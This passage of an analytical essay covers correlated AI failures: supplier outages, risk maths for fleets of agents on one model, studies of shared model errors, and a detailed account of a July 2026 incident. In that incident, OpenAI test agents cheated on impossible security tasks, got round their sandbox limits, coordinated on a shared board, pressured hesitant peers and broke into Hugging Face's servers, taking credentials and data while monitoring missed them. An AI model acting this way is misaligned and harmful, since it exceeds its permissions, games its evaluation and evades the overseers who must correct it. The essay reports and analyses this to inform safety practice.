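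The second supplier also needs enough spare capacity for the first one's customers. The monitoring company ThousandEyes, quoted by CRN, says AI models need specialised, expensive chips that are already in short supply, so providers cannot add capacity as quickly as they can for ordinary websites. If two suppliers each serve half the market and can each handle a fifth more than their usual load, one can serve only 60 per cent of all users when the other fails. A hospital that needs guaranteed service during such a failure has to reserve and pay for capacity in advance.

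### Where a long outage could do permanent harm

None of these failures came close to ruin in the sense used by Taleb and colleagues. They affected millions of people, but most services returned within hours or days, and the rest of the economy could help with repairs. Wide reach makes a loss larger but not permanent, so these failures mostly call for risk management, with special attention to services whose users cannot wait.

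Hospitals are the best-documented case. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked from outside whether hospital systems responded over the internet, and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitors and access to medical images. Among the hospital outages timed in one set of internet scans, 58 per cent ended within six hours and about 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers could not tell from these checks how well staff coped or whether any patients died.

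Cyberattacks give a better idea of what longer failures do. When an attack forces a hospital to work without its systems, the interruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 316 reported harms from 59 studies and from Reddit posts. A delay of minutes or hours can be decisive for patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, while people with cancer or diabetes face danger if treatment or prescriptions stop for longer. The review cites reports that a 2024 attack on a British pathology provider led to 170 incidents of harm and one confirmed death. More than half of the 316 harms come from Reddit, so the total is a poor measure of how common such harms are, but the account of who is most at risk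 is medically plausible.

Emergency calls are just as urgent. When the Verizon mobile network failed in January 2026, officials in Washington, D.C. warned that some customers might be unable to reach 911. Water failures allow slightly more time, because storage tanks can supply a town for a while after the pumps stop. Once the tanks are empty, the town loses its drinking water and the water pressure needed to fight fires. A treatment fault that lets contaminated water through could do permanent harm much sooner.

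Electricity needs the most care because water pumps, telephone networks and hospitals all depend on it. Backup generators help only while they have fuel. Repairs can also depend on the system that has failed. AWS's engineers had to fix some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery. If a power company used one AI supplier to run and restart its grid, and a blackout cut power to that supplier's data centres, neither company could easily recover without the other.

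Operators of these services should have to show that they can work without an AI supplier before they come to depend on it. The exercise should last as long as a realistic interruption. A hospital that can manage on paper records for a day is prepared for an outage like the one at AWS, but not for a 19-day suspension.

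## Many AI agents built on one model

When an AI supplier has an outage, its customers' agents stop working. A flaw in the model can be more dangerous, because the agents keep working and may all do the same harmful thing. The potential harm depends partly on the number of agents, but usually more on whether their failures are connected.

### A million agents

Suppose a company runs a million agents, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful on any given day, such as deleting a customer's records. If they fail independently, they cause about one harmful act a day. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 9 million, so such a day would come roughly once in 25,000 years. With 100 million agents, there would be about 100 harmful acts a day, and usually between 80 and 120. The total harm grows with the number of agents but also becomes more predictable.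 Ordinary risk management therefore works at either size, because the company can budget for repairs and compensation.

Now suppose that all million agents share one trigger, such as an error message that makes the model delete whatever it is working on. All the agents then fail on the same day, about once every 2,700 years on average. The average is still one harmful act a day, but a company that can restore a few customers' records a day cannot handle a million deletions at once.

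Even a small shared part of the risk makes mass harm far more likely. If 1 per cent of each agent's risk comes from the shared trigger and the rest is independent, the chance that all million agents act harmfully on a given day is 1 in 100 million. If the agents were fully independent, the chance of even 20 harmful acts in a day would be about 1 in 6 billion billion. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would estimate the average number of harmful acts correctly but greatly underestimate the chance of mass harm.

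A year without incident would not correct the mistake. The company could point to 365 million days of work by its agents. If the agents were independent, it should have seen about 365 harmful acts, so a clean year would be strong evidence that they were safer than expected. But if they shared a trigger, a clean year would be more than 99.9 per cent likely anyway. The million fields of modified crops with the same added gene raised the same problem.

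Independence between agents is reassuring only if the company can survive a single harmful act. If one act could cause ruin, and each agent had a one-in-a-million chance of committing it each day, a million independent agents would have a 63 per cent chance of causing ruin on the first day. If the agents all acted on one shared trigger, the chance would be one in a million. The number of agents alone would then justify precaution, and independence would increase the danger.

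### A floor under the worst days

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board describe the shared trigger in general mathematical terms. The paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. They study a *fleet*, a population of agents built on the same model or able to affect one another.

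They measure bad outcomes by *expected shortfall*, the average loss over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent of days. Each agent has losses of its own, and a common shock sometimes adds a further loss to every agent. As the fleet grows, the agents' separate losses average out, and the expected shortfall per agent approaches:

M·p / w + m

Here M is the loss per agent when the shock occurs, p is the chance of the shock, w is the share of days that count as the worst, and m is the average of each agent's separate losses. The formula applies when p is at most w.

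For example, suppose each agent loses £1 a day on average through its own mistakes, and a shock that costs £500 per agent strikes on one day in 1,000. The average loss per agent is £1.50 a day. The shock strikes on one in ten of the worst 1 per cent of days, so the average loss on those days is £50 plus £1, or £51. Without the shock, that average would fall to about £1 for a very large fleet. Adding agents can't reduce the £51, because the shock hits every new agent too.

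Nagaraj and Lee also simulated fleets of 256 agents and calculated the reserve per agent that would cover recoverable financial losses in 99 per cent of cases. A single agent needed $2,245. The figure fell to $153 per agent in a fleet of independent agents, but only to $782 in a fleet built on one shared model, so sharing a model removed much of the benefit of pooling. They stress that they chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from real deployments. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a floor exists, but it cannot be used to estimate how high the floor is for any actual fleet.

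### Spread from one agent to another

Agents can also fail one after another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They describe a company where one agent processes new employees and coordinates with others that set up computer access and payroll. If the first agent accepts a false application, the second may give a stranger access to the company's files and the third may start paying him.

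The *branching ratio*, b, is the average number of further agents that one failing agent affects. When b is below 1, successive failures add up like successive price falls in a market crash, so the average outbreak, including the first agent, is 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) agents. That is 2 agents at b = 0.5, 10 at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99. When b is above 1, each round of failures tends to be larger than the last, until there are no more agents for the fault to reach.

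Suppose a failing agent has a 0.0005 chance of affecting any other given agent. The branching ratio is then roughly the number of agents multiplied by 0.0005:

| Agents | Branching ratio | Size of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | About 2 agents on average |
| 1,800 | 0.9 | About 10 agents on average |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | About 58 per cent of agents, if it takes off |
| 6,000 | 3 | About 94 per cent of agents, if it takes off |

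The percentages come from an equation that Nagaraj and Lee take from the study of epidemics. If a share S of the fleet fails, an agent escapes only if none of the failing agents affects it, which has probability e^(−bS), so S = 1 − e^(−bS). At b = 1.5 the solution is about 0.58. This is also the probability that a single failure spreads widely rather than dying out by chance after a few agents.

In this example, adding agents is enough to change the regime. Each agent is as reliable in the fleet of 3,000 as in the fleet of 1,000, yet a failure that seldom spreads far in the smaller fleet can disable most of the larger one. But the calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to affect every other, so each new agent gives all the existing ones another contact. If each agent deals with only ten others and has a 5 per cent chance of affecting each, b is 0.5 whether the fleet has 1,000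 agents or a million. Nagaraj and Lee hold the average number of contacts fixed in this way, so in their model growth alone does not push a fleet over the threshold.

A fault can spread much more easily than the average number of contacts suggests if a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. Suppose 99 agents in 100 have two contacts each and the other has 200, perhaps because it assigns work to the others. The average is about four contacts, so if each contact has a 5 per cent chance of passing on a fault, a calculation based on the average gives b = 0.2. But if the contacts are otherwise random, about half of them lead to a busy agent, which affects about ten others. Each newly affected agent therefore affects about five more on average. It would help a company to identify its busiest agents before counting the contacts of the rest.

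Monitoring works against this kind of spread. If operators isolate failing agents twice as fast, and so halve the number of others each one affects, b falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and the average outbreak is only four agents.

Agents can also affect one another through ordinary language. An agent under an attacker's control might tell another that the finance director has approved a payment, which the second agent would then make with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee give this route its own branching ratio and add it to the ratio for technical faults. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and the persuasion ratio is 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 31 per cent of the fleet. An inspector who checked only shared passwords and network links would have counted only the 0.8 and judged the fleet safe.

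Adding the two ratios is correct only if an agent that another agent has persuaded to do something harmful can also spread the technical fault. If it can spread only the persuasive message, a large outbreak requires one of the ratios to exceed 1 by itself. Neither does in this example, so the outbreak stays small. Nagaraj and Lee think agents in a shared workspace can usually spread both, because the harmful act is often writing something that other agents read.

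### Acts that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee consider review, which catches harmful actions; measures that make actions easier to reverse; and prevention, which removes an agent's ability to perform the action. Their strongest conclusion is that the first two cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible.

In their example, a catastrophic act costs at least $50,000 and occurs in up to about 0.6 per cent of an agent's sessions. The worst 1 per cent of sessions then cost an average of at least $29,700 each, far above their acceptable limit of $2,500. Only preventing catastrophic acts lowers that average; more review and better recovery procedures leave it unchanged.

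The result follows almost directly from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible act. That assumption is reasonable for an alarm that sounds after an agent has published confidential files, but wrong for a bank where a person must approve each large payment before the money leaves. They acknowledge that if review blocks some of these acts, the minimum loss falls in proportion and review becomes a partial substitute for prevention. Review would have to block about 92 per cent of the acts to bring the loss down from $29,700 to $2,500. In their simulation, the acts usually cost more than the $50,000 minimum and the corresponding loss is about $148,000, so review would have to block more than 98 per cent.

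Some approval procedures might be that reliable. Nagaraj and Lee would count a separate approval route outside the agent's control as prevention, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call such a route prevention. The practical difference is whether the check comes before or after the act.

Another of their simulations supports their advice better, because this one lets review block catastrophic acts. Even at its best, review left about 660 of them per million sessions. At that rate, a company with 1,000 sessions a year would see about two every three years, while a company with a million would see nearly two a day. The number of catastrophic acts that get past imperfect review grows with use, so a large fleet needs either far better review than a small one or fewer dangerous permissions.

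The paper extends the argument to monitors and emergency stops that operate while the agents run. In this part of the model, the chance of an irreversible catastrophe depends only on the underlying rate at which such events occur, so it is the same under every monitoring policy. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance would be about 9.5 per cent over a century. This result also depends on an assumption, called commit-exogeneity, which is essentially that nothing the monitors do can affect when an agent commits the irreversible act. If an alarm gave even a few minutes' warning and an operator could stop the agent in that time, the conclusion would no longer hold.

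For a whole fleet, the shared part of the irreversible harm is proportional to the fraction of agents exposed to the common trigger, multiplied by the fraction of the dangerous ability that remains after prevention. Halving either fraction halves this harm, and halving both cuts it to a quarter. Adding more agents does not reduce the harm per agent.

Irreversible harm in this model includes much more than ruin. The main example is a transfer of money that the company cannot recover, typically about $80,000. A large bank could pay for that out of profits or insure against it. If a million agents each made such a transfer on the same day, the loss would be about $80 billion, which could destroy the bank and damage others. The case for precaution depends on the harm being both irreversible and large-scale, and the theorem about detection and reversal establishes only that it is irreversible.

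### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Replacing a shared model with several models helps only if they fail on different occasions. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would, because its failures are correlated.

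*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar language models are. The study used the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions from HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University. To avoid counting models as similar just because both were accurate, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

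On HELM, pairs agreed on 60 per cent of these questions on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions they agreed on 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. This fits the trading experiment, in which more capable models made more similar errors.

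Models sold under different brand names can behave alike. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost no extra protection.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. The firms did best when they used the newest models, even though these were more alike than randomly chosen ones, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A rule that forced firms to use different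 models could therefore make ordinary decisions worse.

Later studies found strong correlations in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the variance formula used for traders, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

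Additional copies of one model add little independent judgement. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents built on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent, a difference within the margin of error.

Some of the measured agreement comes from flawed tests, in which an answer marked wrong may actually be right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and found one on which every model chose the same answer. It attributed this kind of agreement partly to flaws in the test.

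Differences in question difficulty cause a larger problem, because two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will seem to fail together even if they are unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two collections of test answers, allowing for how hard each question was. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

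But they also found that this correction can hide real similarity. Researchers have to judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so if all the models are alike, a shared blind spot looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, and the correlation between them emerged only after they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for HELM.

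In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Grok, on ten sets of questions. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing was on 100 unrelated prompts, based on how much a compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together. The most similar pairs scored about 0.17 for shared errors and the most different about 0.09, so choosing models that write differently may reduce joint failures by about half but does not eliminate them. Their chance level accounts for some wrong answers to a question being more tempting than others, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining agreement may come from questions that are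 hard for every model. They have not yet tested whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

The cause of a shared mistake matters less to someone who depends on these models than the mistake itself. If every available model misreads the same unusual X-ray, buying a second model doesn't protect a hospital, whether the image is hard to read or the models are alike. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because training more varied models could remove a shared blind spot, but a hard case may need a specialist or another test.

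All of this evidence comes from models answering questions, making forecasts and rating job applicants. None of the studies measured how often agents on different models commit the same harmful act on the same day. They give good reason to doubt that models from different companies are independent, but dangerous failures could be more or less correlated than wrong answers are.

### What diversity and separation can fix

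If the company instead divides the million agents that shared one trigger equally among ten models with independent triggers, one of the models fails about once every 270 years, rather than once every 2,700, and each failure affects 100,000 agents. The average harm is the same because failures are ten times as frequent but a tenth as large.

Splitting the million agents across ten models helps if the company can recover from 100,000 failures but not from a million. If 100,000 failures would already be ruinous, splitting them makes ruin ten times as likely. The benefit also depends on the models' triggers being independent. If half of each model's risk comes from something all ten share, such as training data, all million agents still fail on the same day about once every 5,500 years.

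Building agents on different models also slows the spread of a fault. If an attack works on only one of two equally common models, each failing agent can affect half as many others, which halves b.

Separating the agents into groups limits spread more directly. In the example with random contact, dividing 3,000 agents into three isolated groups of 1,000 lowers b from 1.5 to 0.5, so the average outbreak is two agents. In Nagaraj and Lee's version, each agent has as many contacts as before, all within its group, so b stays at 1.5. An outbreak that starts in one group can still reach only 58 per cent of that group, or about 19 per cent of the fleet. An attacker can get around this limit by starting an outbreak in every group. The separation must also cover every route, including messages between agents, which can stop agents from doing their work. For example, the agent that handles new employees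 is of little use if it cannot contact payroll.

Barriers between agents don't stop a common shock, because the shock reaches each agent directly. If all three groups receive the same faulty update, they fail together.

| | Shared trigger | Spread between agents | Ruinous act by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Smaller but more frequent failures, if the models have different flaws | Slower spread, if the fault affects only some models | No protection |
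| Separate groups | No protection | Limits an outbreak that starts in one group | No protection |
| Removing the dangerous permission | Prevents the act | Prevents the act, though other faults may spread | Prevents the act |

Nagaraj and Lee also describe how agents can fail together even if they run on different models and share no faults. Suppose each agent partly copies the others, adding a fraction λ of their average behaviour to its own. The harm from the agents' separate mistakes is then multiplied by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2 on a calm day and 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5. All the agents become more harmful at the same time because they all copy one another more.

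There is little evidence for this so far. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models made investment decisions after seeing what others had done. The models copied less than people did, following their own information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals. In some situations, the models copied more when told to maximise profit. Nobody has yet tested whether agents defer to one another more under stress, as the theory requires. If they do, the remedy is to change the instructions that make them defer, or to keep groups of agents in separate conditions, though separation is difficult in a crisis that affects a whole market.

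Operators can test for spread before it causes harm. They could give one agent a harmless marked instruction, count how many others act on it, and repeat the test as the fleet grows. If b is 0.5 with 1,000 agents and 0.75 with 1,500, they should expect to reach the threshold at about 2,000 and can stop or separate the agents before then. For the risk of spread, operators can therefore rely on ordinary risk management and grow the fleet in steps.

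Agents built on one model may share a trigger, an input that makes all of them misbehave. The trigger may be just as present in ten agents as in a million, and a test will reveal it only if someone happens to include that input. A company that wants to run a million agents on one model should therefore ask what would happen if all of them misused their permissions on the same day. If it could not recover, it should remove some of those permissions or run fewer agents, even if every test so far has gone well.

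## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. OpenAI was testing the agents and meant each to work alone. Almost all of them ran on one model, so the attack is a real case for checking the theory of how fleets of agents fail.

Most of what outsiders know about the attack comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI conducted the first, and the second is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

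They had six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their written account. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also asked them to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its work. Their counts are therefore estimates.

### The test and the message board

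OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and use security flaws. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that were not supposed to give them open access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability.

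Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended flaw can't be used to break into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some agents had enough computing time to keep trying for days, and many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found traces of other agents in an internal store of software packages that all the sandboxes used.

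On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a note there asking for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would also check how they had obtained each answer. They sought information about this grader in data at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

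### The attack and how it ended

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. A few assigned work to the rest, and many specialised in one part of the attack.

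OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and gained administrator-level access to some of the systems that manage them. They obtained company credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data to public pages. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached the company's products. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

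At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues count as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI's tests continued, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used material earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the model behind most of the attack.

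### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access |
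| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test but let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
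| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

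OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to connect its agents with the attack, and about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of a message board and the alert of 19 July. By comparison, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, and OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o after about three days. Those faults were visible because they crashed computers and annoyed users. The agents caused no such disruption for OpenAI's customers, and the people responsible for handling the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating.

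OpenAI has software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the software. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June, investigated it and correctly identified the test responsible, but the agents kept running.

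### Shared tendencies, influence and missing separation

The attack could show that copies of a model share a harmful tendency, that agents draw one another into harmful behavior, or simply that OpenAI had not separated the agents. The reports contain evidence for all three, but it is stronger for some than for others.

About 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents repeatedly did the same thing without learning it from one another, which is the best evidence that they shared a tendency. They had used message boards in May and June, and OpenAI erased the last one when it rebuilt the software store. On 8 July they started two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

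OpenAI also found a likely cause in the training. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they had no legitimate reason to access, and some received rewards for results they obtained by cheating. The effects carried over to every copy of the finished model.

Copies with the same tendency behaved differently. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent used the board. The rest would not necessarily have resisted, since many had solvable tasks, less time or no knowledge of the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join if they had harder tasks and did more reasoning. An impossible task combined with plenty of time seems to have been a shared trigger. A few agents found the board, recognised the attack as wrong and refused to take part. Out of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found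 only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did so.

There is also strong evidence that the agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, about 20 per cent were taking part before one agent demonstrated a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90 per cent. Some of these agents may only have needed to learn the method, but others changed their minds under pressure. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and gave it a six-minute deadline.

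Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail the test, because others told them the results would help hundreds of agents. Agents could also restrain each other. One suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulation.

Neither report estimates the branching ratio. An estimate would be difficult, because an agent that joined after reading a message might have found the same opportunity by itself. But a board that every agent can read lets each new agent reach all the others, and under that condition adding agents makes a fleet more fragile.

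The lack of separation is the best established of the three. Every sandbox could access the same software store, which its makers had not designed to hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI had assumed that the agents were isolated but had not made sure. When OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July, it blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found others within about two days.

These causes made one another worse. Better separation would not have removed the tendency to cheat. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task had already tried, apparently without help, to get around the limits on its internet access, and failed. But Wijk and colleagues believe that the group did several things that even a long-running agent could not have done alone. With real separation, OpenAI would probably have had many small attempts at cheating instead of one large attack. And if the agents had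 all been inclined to refuse, the board would have done little harm.

The investigators could not measure how much each cause contributed. To do so, they would have had to repeat the test without a board or put a different company's model on the same board. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce its tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The shared tendency therefore depends heavily on the setting, which a company can change without retraining the model.

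### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of its own test, with safeguards off. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has described incidents involving the institute as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

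Ten runs out of 122 is a rate of 8.2 per cent. If runs are independent and the rate stays the same, the chance that at least one of 50 runs includes an unsanctioned action is:

1 − (1 − 10/122)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99

With only 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4.5 to 14 per cent. The chance of seeing this behaviour at least once in 50 runs would then be from 90 to more than 99.9 per cent. A team that runs dozens of such tests should therefore expect to see it, even though any single run probably won't show it.

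If the runs instead shared one trigger, the chance of any trouble would be only 8.2 per cent, but the trouble would affect all 50 runs. The actions also seem to have clustered within runs. The 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, whereas 19 actions scattered at random would have affected about 18. This suggests that an agent that has overstepped once is more likely to do so again, although the numbers are small.

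Testers measured the 8.2 per cent rate with safeguards switched off, whereas customers normally use the model with them on. The rate also depends on the tasks, tools and time that the testers chose, so it does not apply to ordinary deployment. As an illustration, if ordinary safeguards reduced the rate a hundredfold, as OpenAI's did in its own comparison, the chance of at least one unsanctioned action in 50 runs would fall to about 4 per cent. A company with a million runs a day would still have about 820 affected runs daily, and the harm would depend on what those agents had permission to do.

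### Engineering fault or warning

Many of the failures at OpenAI were ordinary. Its agents shared a service that did not keep users apart, its monitoring did not cover the tests, and its staff did not pass on what they had seen. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, concentrates on these gaps in monitoring and governance. Security engineers have long known the remedies, which include giving each program as little access as possible and placing several independent barriers around it. OpenAI is now adopting these measures more widely. On this view, the attack is a reason to improve risk management but provides little evidence about AI in general.

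OpenAI also calls the attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it may be the last such warning. No person directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents found flaws unknown to the software's makers. They organised themselves in a few days, and OpenAI did not realise what they were doing. If agents can spread a harmful plan before people notice it, a company cannot count on correcting its mistakes in time.

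The events of early July support the second view on one important point. OpenAI applied known security practice before the attack. After finding a break-in, it closed the routes it could identify and rebuilt the software store. Four days after it restarted the tests, the agents were inside Hugging Face. The repairs were reasonable for an ordinary intruder, but staff did not realise they were dealing with many agents that could cooperate and would look for another way in. Known remedies may well be enough, but only if a company understands what its agents are doing.

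The attack spread to many of the agents but affected few organisations. The agents seriously compromised Hugging Face and OpenAI, and made limited use of accounts at other services. OpenAI was slow to detect the attack, while Hugging Face detected it much faster and ended the agents' access about two days after the first break-in. The companies could reverse most of the damage by rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the private data.

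The attack was nowhere near ruin by the standard of Taleb and colleagues. But the harm stayed limited partly because the agents were looking for information and had little reason to destroy anything. One agent had credentials that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's running servers, but held back because it judged the risk unethical. Companies should not depend on that restraint, especially if their agents can reach a power grid or a hospital's records.

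The case supports a limited form of precaution. Before a company runs thousands of capable agents with their safeguards off, it should have to show that they cannot reach one another or the outside world, and it should stop the test if it finds that they can. OpenAI has adopted part of this rule. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

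## The EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk

OpenAI decided for itself whether its cybersecurity tests should continue, but a company that offers its models in the European Union also has to satisfy a regulator. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on the *providers* (in practice, mostly the developers) of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office.

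### A definition that does not require ruin

Article 51 of the Act classifies models using a three-part definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market through the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

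The Act does not require the harm to be irreversible or global, which are both conditions in the 2014 paper by Taleb and colleagues. Recital 110 of the Act's preamble gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, models that copy themselves, and a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city".

Suppose criminals could use a very advanced model to shut down every hospital in a city for a week, and no weaker model would help them nearly as much. This would probably be a systemic risk under the Act. Some patients might die, but the city would recover, so the harm would fall far short of ruin.

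Irreversibility does appear in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Code treats difficulty of reversal as one of several features that contribute to systemic risk, along with speed and compounding effects, so a risk can qualify as systemic without being hard to reverse.

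The 2014 paper could require near-certain safety because its rule covered so few activities. The EU's lawmakers chose a much wider category of risk, which includes many harms from which society would recover. Banning every model that poses such a risk would be hard to justify, and the lawmakers attached milder consequences instead.

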